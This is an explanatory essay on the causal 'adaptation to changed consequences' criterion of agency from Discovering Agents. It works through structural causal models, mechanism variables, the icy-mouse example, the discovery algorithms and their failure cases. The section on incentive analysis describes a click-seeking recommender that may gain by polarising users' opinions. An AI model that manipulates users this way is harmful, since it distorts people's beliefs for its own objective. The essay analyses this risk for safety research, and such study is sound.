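# Adaptation to changed consequences as a causal criterion of agency

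## The proposal and the causal ideas it uses

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts in order to bring something about. In economics textbooks, consumers, firms and governments are agents by assumption. Outside textbooks, someone has to work out which systems are agents, and good results are a poor guide. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe may reduce the flow of water as well as almost anything could. Judged by outcome alone, it is as successful as a firm that sets exactly the price that maximizes its profit.

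*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of cases to explain how the firm differs from the rock. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change its price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. The firm sets its price because of the effects that price has, whereas the rock fits the pipe by accident.

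The six authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, turned the contrast into a definition. Agents are systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world ...". A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. This definition, or adaptation criterion, concerns what a system would do under changed conditions, so a firm that has charged one price for twenty years in an unchanging market can still satisfy it, and a record of its past prices can't show whether it does.

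The idea is rooted in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's older view that an agent's behaviour is moved by reasons. It is also a minimal notion of agency, and Kenton and colleagues distinguish it from richer accounts that require self-awareness or planning. Its wording doesn't require the system to be clever, or even to adapt well. Some later definitions are stricter about how well the system must adapt. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), adaptation is one of three conditions of agency, and it counts only if it "maintains or improves performance toward the objective".

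### Why incentive analysis needed a definition

The researchers who proposed the definition had a practical reason for wanting one. Several of them worked on predicting, from a diagram of a training set-up, what an AI system would have an incentive to do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and aims for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks. Because the opinions lie on a causal path from the posts to the clicks, the algorithm may gain by changing them, for instance by showing polarising posts that make later clicks easier to predict. Designers can see this risk from the diagram before they train anything.

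The inference depends on someone having already labelled the posts as the decision and the clicks as the goal. Kenton and colleagues complain that in practice the model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification", and a wrong label can spoil the safety analysis built on it. Their announcement of the work, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), asks how anyone knows when such a diagram is accurate.

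In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately raised a doubt that shows how this can go wrong. Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), have two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring, and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. A modeller could reasonably label only the critic as a decision maker, with accurate estimates as its goal. Incentive analysis would then imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the two parts together are plainly trained to influence both. The error comes from the labelling, since every later step is sound. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose assigning the labels by experiment, using algorithms that turn the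 results of interventions into a labelled diagram.

*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) qualifies the original abstract by adding that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The first qualification matters because the same system can receive different labels in models with different variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency itself is relative in this way.

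### Causal graphs, models and interventions

The criterion refers to actions influencing the world. "Influence" is meant in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, explains this with a garden sprinkler. Turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does not change whether the sprinkler is on today.

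A causal graph records such facts. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while everything else in the graph stays fixed. Here the graph is a single arrow from sprinkler to grass. Suppose the sprinkler is on 30 percent of the time, and the grass always turns green when it is on and turns green 30 percent of the time when it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30 to about 59 percent, but someone who paints the grass green should leave it at 30. An intervention removes a variable from the influence of its usual causes, so the variable's new value is not evidence about them. Causal modellers therefore write "do(grass = green)" for the painting, to distinguish it from observing that the grass is green.

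A structural causal model replaces the probabilities with exact rules. Each variable gets a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a background term. All the randomness is in the background terms, which the model does not explain. In the garden, rain can be the background term. Suppose the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if and only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. The model can then answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, if the sprinkler ran and the grass is green, would the grass have been green had the sprinkler stayed off? Because the sprinkler ran, we know it did not rain. If the weather stays dry and the sprinkler is switched off, the grass is not green.

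In these terms, an intervention replaces one function with another. A hard intervention replaces the function with a constant, so that the sprinkler is on regardless of the weather. A soft intervention replaces it with a different rule, such as running the sprinkler on a timer or only on Sundays.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

To add an agent to a structural causal model, the modeller sorts the variables into three types. Chance variables take values determined by how the world works. Utility variables are numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. For a decision variable, the modeller specifies only which other variables the agent can observe when it decides, and the agent supplies the function that sets the decision variable's value. This function is called a decision rule, and an agent's policy consists of its decision rules for all its decisions. Once every agent has a policy,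 no function is missing and the model is an ordinary structural causal model again. A game graph is the diagram of such a problem, with each decision and utility assigned to the agent it belongs to. A game graph with only one agent is usually called a causal influence diagram, and the diagrams in *Agent Incentives* are of this kind.

Suppose the sprinkler has an owner, Mr Jones, who wants green grass and can see whether it is raining. Rain is then a chance variable, the sprinkler a decision and the greenness of the grass a utility. One good policy is to water if and only if it is dry. Under this policy Mr Jones waters on some days and not on others, but this does not count as adaptation because he is applying the same rule to different inputs. He adapts, in the criterion's sense, if he replaces the lawn with a grass that needs less water and starts leaving the sprinkler off on some dry days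 too.

### Object-level and mechanism variables

The new lawn changed how the grass responds to water, but an ordinary causal graph has no variable for that response, only one for how green the grass is. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add one in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, and Kenton and colleagues adopted the method from their manuscript before it was published. Each variable in the original graph, called an object-level variable, stands for something that happens in one run of the situation, such as whether the sprinkler is on today. It is paired with a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. This rule is the grass's response to water in one case and Mr Jones's policy for the sprinkler in the other.

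The statistician Philip Dawid drew similar variables in 2002, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that no arrows led into them in his diagrams. The newer models allow such arrows, so they drop the assumption, which much causal modelling relies on, that mechanisms are independent of one another. The assumption is reasonable for most of nature. For example, some countries have more mountains than others, but the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. The assumption fails for Mr Jones because his policy is a mechanism that depends on another mechanism, the lawn's response to water. In the graph, an arrow runs from the lawn's response to his policy, but no such arrow runs from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock. Roughly, the criterion for agency is having a policy that depends on how the rest of the world works.

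MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, call this "backwards causality", because the consequences of an action seem to drive the action. It stops seeming paradoxical once we separate the two kinds of variable. The arrow starts from a fact about how this lawn responds to water, which was true before Mr Jones decided anything, so tomorrow's grass is not affecting today's sprinkler.

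It is less obvious how to divide a real system into object-level variables and mechanisms. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper, Ryan Carey objected that the criterion works well on diagrams whose variables are already neatly divided, but that in a physical system it isn't clear which part is the policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but answered that repetition often provides it. When a program plays a row of slot machines many times, the machine it picks and the payout it gets in each round are object-level variables. The odds of each machine and the program's rule for picking among them carry over between rounds, so they are mechanisms. This answer works well for systems that repeatedly face the same situation, but less well for a choice that comes only once.

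### Changes before and after the policy is settled

Whether a system reacts to a change depends a great deal on when the change happens. Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies and can adapt to, from post-policy interventions, which happen too late for agents to adapt. In their job market example, a worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working, and decides whether to hire. The worker gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

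Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm does not find out. The firm keeps its existing hiring rule. If it hires graduates, the worker gets 3.5 on average. If it rejects graduates, which can be part of a stable arrangement in which nobody studies, the worker gets −1.5.

If the firm knows beforehand that every worker must take a degree, the degree gives it no information about temperament. The firm then does best to hire, since it expects to gain 0.5 by hiring and to lose 0.5 by refusing. By the same payoffs, the bad outcome disappears and the worker gets 3.5 on average. Hammond and colleagues themselves work through a different announced change, a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. The firm again hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff rises to 4.25 because fewer workers take a degree.

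In a graph with both mechanism and object-level variables, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable and can affect the policies through the graph's arrows. A post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable and leaves every policy unchanged. Real cases can be mixed, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to agents who each see some interventions and miss others. Only pre-policy interventions are informative for the adaptation criterion. If the lawn is replaced while Mr Jones is away and he waters it as before on his return, we learn only that nobody told him about the change.

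### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main illustration, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if not.

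| Object-level variable | Type | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, the direction the mouse chooses | decision | the mouse's decision rule |
| *X*, the square it ends up in | chance | how slippery the ice is (*p*) |
| *U*, whether it gets the cheese | utility | where the cheese tends to be (*q*) |

The object-level arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. The mouse sees nothing before it moves, so its decision rule is either to pick a side or to choose one at random with some fixed probability. If it goes right, it gets the cheese if the cheese is on the right and it doesn't slip, or if the cheese is on the left and it does. The total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left gives a probability of 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

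An experimenter can intervene on the variables or on the mechanisms. Picking up the mouse after it has chosen and putting it in the left-hand square changes *X* for that run but leaves the mechanisms unchanged. Scattering sand on the ice and leaving it there changes *p*, and moving the cheese to the left on most days from then on changes *q*. A mouse that goes through many runs can learn about changes to *p* or *q* and choose differently because of them.

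## How the test is carried out, step by step

The mouse example states which variable is a decision and which is a utility. Kenton and colleagues use two algorithms to find this out by experiment. Algorithm 1 turns the results of interventions into a causal graph and marks some of its arrows. Algorithm 2 uses the marked arrows to identify which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which of them belong to the same agent.

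### Drawing the arrows

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the mouse's decision rule depends on how slippery the ice is. She intervenes to fix every variable except the decision rule, sets the ice to one level of slipperiness and then another, and compares the decision rules the mouse settles on. If they differ, she draws an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. If they don't, she repeats the comparison with the other variables fixed at different values, and she leaves the arrow out only if changing the ice makes no difference under any combination of those values. Algorithm 1 begins by doing this for every ordered pair of variables. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, because the experimenter intervenes on every variable except the one whose response she is observing.

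The mouse example has six variables, three at the object level and a mechanism for each, which makes thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs have arrows. Two arrows link the object-level variables, one from the mouse's choice to its position and one from its position to the cheese. Three connect each object-level variable to its own mechanism. The last two run to the mouse's decision rule, one from the ice and one from the placement of the cheese, and whether the mouse counts as an agent depends on these two.

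The algorithm also checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. But the modeller must first say which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues count this against the method. They draw the same mouse with no variables marked as mechanisms, and the algorithm finds no agent, although the two drawings describe the same situation. One could answer that a drawing without mechanisms leaves out the experiments that matter. Even so, the modeller has to supply the division that Carey questioned before the method can find an agent.

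### The mouse in numbers

If the mouse avoids slipping with probability *p* and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*, going right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), so going right is better if *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it, and going left is better if one is above and the other below.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Better direction |
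|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

When the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the policy flips, and she can draw an arrow from the cheese to the decision rule. When she makes the ice more slippery, so that *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the mouse gets cheese less often but still has no reason to turn left. If she stopped there, she would conclude that the mouse ignores the ice, and if she had tested only this change, she would miss the agent altogether. While the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse would turn left only if *p* fell below one half. The floor would then have to send the mouse the wrong way more often than not, which a moving floor might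 do but ordinary ice would not.

The table also shows why the other variables have to stay fixed, and why the test needs more than one fixed setting. If the experimenter both reverses the floor and moves the cheese (*p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.1), the two changes cancel and the mouse goes right as before. If she fixes the cheese at *q* = 0.5, changing the floor makes no difference, because the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it does.

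### Terminal edges

Both the ice and the cheese now have arrows into the decision rule, but the mouse wants the cheese and cares which square it stands on only because of the cheese. To distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants for its effects, the experimenter cuts variables off from their effects, for example by handing out cheese equally often wherever the mouse ends up. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, meaning a change to a variable's mechanism after which the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. Like the sand on the ice, it has to be a lasting change that the mouse can learn about.

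An arrow from a mechanism to a policy is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- The policy still responds to the mechanism when the variable that the mechanism governs has no effects. This shows that the agent values the variable for itself and not only for what it leads to.
- The policy stops responding to the mechanism when the decision has no effects. This shows that the policy was responding because of what the decision brings about.

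The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse still changes its policy when the cheese's usual location changes. To remove the effects of the mouse's choice, the experimenter can install a conveyor belt that carries the mouse to the right whichever way it turns. Whatever it chooses, the mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9 if the cheese is usually on the right and 0.1 if it is usually on the left, so it has no reason to change its policy when the usual location changes.

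The arrow from the ice fails the test because the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese, so once the experimenter hands out cheese equally often in both squares, slipping no longer affects its chance of getting any, and its policy stops responding to the ice.

The response must stop when the decision has no effects because mechanisms can depend on one another without anyone deciding anything. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. If engineers fit the model to past users, a change in how people's opinions react to posts will change the model's predictions. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. But the predicted clicks have no effects in the diagram, so this dependence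 can't exist for the sake of any effect. The condition keeps the algorithm from classifying predicted clicks as a decision.

This condition also makes the formal test stricter than the one-sentence definition. For example, a mouse might always turn towards the side where the cheese usually is, even on the conveyor belt. Under Algorithm 1, the arrow from the cheese is not terminal, because the mouse's response continues when turning achieves nothing. The same behaviour would seem to count as adaptation under the one-sentence definition, because the mouse's policy changes when the cheese moves.

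### From terminal edges to agents

Algorithm 2 classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, regardless of the edges' direction. It then drops the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows, which gives a game graph.

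For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from the placement of the cheese to the decision rule. The algorithm therefore correctly labels the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph. Kenton and colleagues also try the algorithm on a program that makes two decisions in a row, each of which a human may override. Terminal edges run from a single utility to both decision rules, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. In the actor-critic system, the terminal edges form two separate groups, so the algorithm finds two agents.

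Dropping the mechanisms can remove important information about incentives. *Agent Incentives* judged the recommender with the user model to be safe because, in its diagram, the user's changed opinions lie on no path from the posts to the predicted clicks. The graph from Algorithm 1 shows a longer route: the way opinions react affects the predicted clicks, and the rule for predicted clicks affects the policy. The recommender would therefore adapt if its posts began to influence people differently, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence. They add that *Agent Incentives* probably assumed a user model built in some other way. Both versions have the same game graph, so a designer can't tell them apart from that graph alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis from such diagrams is trustworthy only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision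 variables.

### The correctness theorem

Theorem 1 in *Discovering Agents* says that if a system really is a game that meets five assumptions, then Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns its true game graph. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from its decisions to its utilities tie them all into one group, which is separate from every other agent's group.
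2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, the agent chooses among them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its object-level causes by any deterministic rule she likes.

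The proof constructs an experiment that can detect any decision. By the first assumption, a path leads from the decision to one of the agent's own utilities. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent picks one option and 0 if it picks the other. In the mouse example, she removes the ice (*p* = 1) and always puts the cheese on the right (*q* = 1). A mouse that maximises expected utility goes right. When she then reverses only the last link, by always putting the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left. If the utility had effects, she could cut them off and the mouse would still switch. If she instead cuts the decision off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and the fixed order of preference keeps the mouse from switching. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule is therefore terminal,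 and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the decision and the utility.

The proof must also rule out false labels. When a variable that is not a utility, such as the mouse's position, is cut off from its effects, changing its mechanism can't affect anything the agent values. A maximising agent therefore doesn't respond, and the edge is not terminal. The fourth assumption prevents any variable that is not a decision from being labelled as one. The grouping is correct because terminal edges only join an agent's utilities to its own decisions, and the first assumption keeps different agents' groups apart.

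The theorem assumes a system that already contains agents and shows that experiments can recover the labels. It does not show that everything the algorithm labels as a decision really is one, and it rules out false decisions almost directly by assumption. Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the one that excludes interesting cases and call the others "more benign", but the second is demanding. Real mice make mistakes, and a mouse that reliably follows the cheese but gets confused by a reversed floor adapts its policy without maximising expected utility in every situation.

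Maximising expected utility also shows very little if the utility can be anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that every variable maximises a constant utility. The rock in the pipe does, for example. Because that framework defines agents by their rational responses, it needs the further condition that an agent is non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Algorithm 1 doesn't need this condition because it draws no arrow where there is no response.

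### Finding a decision with less

An experimenter who only wants to avoid missing any decisions needs much less than the five assumptions. The model must include either the agent's utility or a variable on the path from the decision to the utility. The agent must care about that variable enough for its mechanism to affect what the agent does. Some change that the experimenter can make must alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change, which usually means being able to learn about it. Moving the cheese from right to left meets these conditions, so the experimenter doesn't need to remove the ice or assume that the mouse never errs.

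The drawback is false positives. Suppose the experimenter leaves the cheese out of her model and records only the mouse's choice and its position. The mouse still turns left if she reverses the floor, but its position now has no effects in the model, so the arrow from the floor counts as terminal. The algorithm correctly finds the decision but wrongly reports that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. This may be a good tradeoff for someone looking for unnoticed agents, because they will look more closely at a false alarm but not at a decision the algorithm missed.

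### What the test costs

The method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because for each ordered pair of variables the experimenter may have to try every combination of settings of all the others. If each of the mouse's six variables had only two possible values, there would be 30 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 480 in total. With twenty such variables, there would be 380 pairs with 262,144 combinations each, or almost 100 million. When a reader asked in the comments under the forum post how much computation the method would need, Kenton had not considered the question in detail but thought that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, not counting the combinations for each pair.

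Mechanisms usually have many more than two possible values. A two-valued variable with one two-valued cause can depend on it by four different deterministic rules. With three such causes there are 256 rules, and with five there are more than four billion. Under the theorem's fifth assumption, all of these rules are available. The system may also need many runs to finish adapting to each new setting.

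The experimenter can stop as soon as she sees a response, so she may find an existing arrow quickly. To be certain that an arrow is absent, she has to try every intervention. Terminal edges also require exhaustive testing, because for each one she must establish that the policy does *not* respond once the decision has no effects.

Kenton and colleagues mention some faster methods of causal discovery, but these usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables into coarser ones. He expected that this would rarely change whether the test finds any agency, though it could change the number of agents and the labels, but he had no results to support this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* calls the algorithm theoretical and offers a measure that is easier to compute. Asked about the algorithm's efficiency, Everitt replied that the main value of the work is conceptual and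 that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". This fits how Kenton and colleagues use the method in their paper. In the worked examples, someone who already understands the system reasons out what each intervention would do, which takes little effort. Nobody can do that for a system they don't understand, which is where an actual experiment would be most useful.

### A human and a robot with one utility

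Kenton and colleagues give two cases in which the test fails, both of which violate the first assumption. One is the assistance game, a model of a robot that helps a human. The human knows their own preferences, while the robot has to infer them from what the human does. The human and the robot each make two decisions, and they share the same utility. Terminal edges run from the utility's mechanism to all four decision rules. The rules therefore form a single group, and Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into one agent.

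The modeller can't prevent this by drawing one utility for the human and another for the robot, because the two would be the same quantity under two names, and no experiment could change one while holding the other fixed. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* describes a similar problem with two agents who both care how many bicycles there are, one wanting more and the other fewer. Their utilities are related logically rather than causally, so the paper's framework treats a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as a variable itself.

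Kenton and colleagues think that Algorithm 1 draws the right graph here and that the error lies in the rule for grouping decisions. They suggest using the arrows between decision rules to separate the agents. An agent with a good enough memory can settle its last decision rule first and then work backwards, so the dependence among its rules runs in one direction. In the assistance game, the human's best way of signalling a preference and the robot's best way of reading signals depend on each other. This mutual dependence could show that there are two agents. With this change, however, a single forgetful agent might also be counted as two.

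### An agent whose decision does not lead to its utility

In the other failure, one agent's decision affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects the utilities of both. For example, a tram company might decide each day whether to inspect tickets. Passengers would not know whether an inspector was coming when they decided whether to buy a ticket. A ticket would cost 2, and the fine for travelling without one would be 20. The fines would go to the city and inspections would cost the company nothing, so the company would care only about ticket sales.

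The company's *policy* on inspections affects ticket sales, but an inspection today has no effect on today's sales because the passengers have already decided whether to buy. Passengers who know the inspection rate buy tickets if it is above 10 percent, since the expected fine is then more than 2. If the city halved the fine, the rate would have to exceed 20 percent, and a sensible company would inspect more often. The company seems as clear an example of an agent as the firm that sets its price.

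The test fails to identify the company as an agent. The object-level graph has no path from inspections to sales, and under the second assumption, each agent chooses its best policy while taking the other agents' policies as given. With the passengers' policy given, all inspection rates are equally good for the company, so it never has a reason to change its rate. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both inspections and sales as chance variables and identifies only the passengers as agents.

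Holding the other variables fixed adds to the problem, because a company that knows the experimenter has fixed the passengers' policy has nothing to adapt to, even if it thinks ahead. The company would still adapt if it went on believing that passengers would react to its policy, an attitude that *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* calls first mover rationality. But then terminal edges would run to the company's decision rule from both its own utility and the passengers' utility, and Algorithm 2 would merge the company with its passengers. Correcting the assumption about how agents choose would therefore not be enough, and Kenton and colleagues leave open how to generalise the algorithm.

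### Agents that decide in different ways

Whether the tram company adapts depends on which consequences it considers, those of today's inspection or those of its policy. Philosophers have long disagreed about the closely related question of which consequences a rational agent should count. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the main answers correspond to different operations on the same kind of graph.

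The first example is Newcomb's problem. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. In the graph, the player's choice affects the winnings directly. The player's decision rule also affects them through the prediction, which depends on that rule.

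Under *causal decision theory*, the player intervenes on the choice. This doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. Under *evidential decision theory*, the player treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the player should take one. Under *functional decision theory*, the player intervenes on the decision rule. This also changes the prediction, so the player should again take one box.

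These players adapt to different changes. If the predictor's accuracy falls to 50 percent and the players know it, taking one box is worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000, so the evidential and functional players switch to taking both. (They become indifferent at an accuracy of 50.05 percent.) The causal player was already taking both and changes nothing. If the experimenter instead keeps the predictor accurate and replaces the $1,000 in the transparent box with a $1,000 debt, the causal player switches to taking only the opaque box, which the other two already do. An experimenter who tried only one change would think some players don't adapt.

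Algorithm 1 would not include the first change. When it fixes the predictor's mechanism, it also fixes the probability that the million is in the box, regardless of the player's decision rule. Under all three theories, the player should then take both boxes. When the experimenter fixed the passengers' policy, that intervention also removed the route by which the decision rule mattered.

MacDermott and colleagues separate two features that functional decision theory combines. The first, which they call being updateless, is that it evaluates the whole decision rule without first taking into account what the agent has observed. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing it full. Players who follow causal or evidential decision theory take the extra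 $1,000 even when they see the million. The predictor usually foresees this, so they average $11,000, whereas a player who could commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind would average about $990,000.

The other feature is an unusual notion of causation. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate. Each does best by defecting against a cooperator, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If intervening on one program's policy means altering that one copy, the twin is unaffected. If it means altering what the shared code computes wherever it runs, the twin changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second notion logical causation. Combining the two features in every possible way gives six theories:

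| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, but not updateless | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

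The tram company that thinks ahead needs only the first of these features. Its policy affects passengers by ordinary causation, through what they hear about inspections, so an updateless causal agent in its place would adapt to a smaller fine. An experimenter can test this by changing the fine and observing whether the policy changes. Logical causation is harder to test because, as MacDermott and colleagues concede, nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment.

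A modeller can allow for different ways of deciding when drawing the graph. Hammond and colleagues make the relevance of a mechanism to a decision rule depend on the agent's principle of choice, so the same game can have different arrows for agents who follow different principles. Theorem 1 fixes one principle in advance, and an experimenter who doesn't know how a system decides can't be sure it is the right one.

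## What it takes for a system to be informed of a change

The one-sentence version of the criterion omits the condition that a system can adapt only to changes it has found out about, as with Mr Jones and his replaced lawn. Kenton and colleagues add this condition when they explain their examples, saying that the firm "was made aware" of the change, and likewise the mouse with the cheese. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* includes it in its wording of the definition, where agents are systems that would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions had different effects.

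Requiring that the system be aware of the change is reasonable, but it causes two problems for an experimental test. Awareness is ordinarily a state of mind, and the test was supposed to find agents without assuming that they have minds. The requirement also lets someone excuse any system that fails, for example by saying that the rock would have changed its size if it had known about the wider pipe. To prevent this, the experimenter has to decide what counts as informing the system before she sees the result.

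### Repetition in place of awareness

Kenton and colleagues solve the problem by repeating the situation. The mouse goes onto the ice many times, and it can revise its decision rule only between runs, using what happened in earlier ones. A mechanism intervention holds in every run, so the mouse experiences its consequences repeatedly. The experimenter measures the policy by watching many runs after learning has settled, though measuring a probability exactly would take infinitely many. An object-level intervention changes only a single run after that point, which is too late for the mouse to adapt.

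Being aware of a change then means having operated under it long enough to learn. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* uses the program that plays slot machines (a bandit problem) to show how this produces the arrow from the world to the policy.

The diagram has two rounds, each with a choice and a payout. The mechanism for each choice is the program's rule for that round, and the mechanism for each payout is the machines' odds in that round. Within each round, an arrow runs from the choice to the payout. Arrows also run from the first choice and the first payout to the program's rule for the second round, because the program learns from the first round.

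As a numerical example of the diagram, suppose the program has two machines and plays the left one first. It plays left again if that machine pays and right if it doesn't. The left machine pays 80 percent of the time, so with probability 0.8 the rule for the second round is "play left".

The first step is to marginalise the first round, which means dropping its choice and payout from the diagram while keeping any influence that passed through them. The first-round odds affected the second-round rule through the first payout, so removing the payout leaves an arrow directly from those odds to that rule.

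The second step is to merge the mechanisms, so that the two sets of odds become one variable and the two rules become another. Intervening on a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means looking at the second round only. If the experimenter lowers the left machine's odds to 20 percent in both rounds, the probability that the program plays left in the second round falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If she lowers them only in the second round, the probability stays at 0.8, because the program makes its second choice before it can see any result of the new odds. The merged graph has an arrow from the odds to the rule only because the first-round odds affect the second-round rule.

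Kenton and colleagues mark this arrow as terminal because the second payout has no further effects, and Algorithm 2 then labels the choice a decision and the payout a utility. But the simple program above would not pass the full test. If the experimenter makes the payout equally likely on both machines, the program plays left in the second round with probability 0.8 when the shared payout probability is 80 percent, and with probability 0.2 when it is 20 percent. The program still reacts to the change even though its choice no longer affects the chance of a payout, so the arrow fails the second condition for a terminal edge. A program that had tried both machines hundreds of times would have found them equally good and had no reason to react. The first round in the diagram must therefore represent a long history of learning.

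### Adaptation and response to input

To tell adaptation from response to input, the experimenter should compare what the system does with the same input before and after the consequences of its actions change. Suppose a woman in the shower turns the handle left when the water is too cold and right when it is too hot. She may do both several times in one morning, but she is following a single rule. Then a plumber connects the pipes the wrong way round, so that turning left makes the water colder. After a few unpleasant mornings, she turns right when the water is too cold. Her response to the same input has reversed, so her policy has changed.

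The rule "turn the handle whichever way has lately warmed the water" describes the woman's behaviour both before and after the plumber's visit. Under this description, her memories are another input to her policy, and the policy never changed. The slot-machine program can also be described as following one permanent rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. Kenton and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by letting a policy respond only to what the system observes in the current run, and by treating whatever the system learned from earlier runs as part of the policy itself. If each shower counts as a run, the woman's policy changed, so she has adapted.

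### Telling a system directly

Telling people about a change is quicker than having them learn it through repetition. The plumber, for example, can leave a note. Kenton and colleagues mention natural language as an easy way to tell humans that their actions have new consequences. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a formal counterpart, in which the policy is π(*d* | observations, σ), where *d* is the decision and σ specifies which change is in force. The agent has to do well under each σ without retraining. Richens and Everitt chose announced changes because they are the easier kind. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

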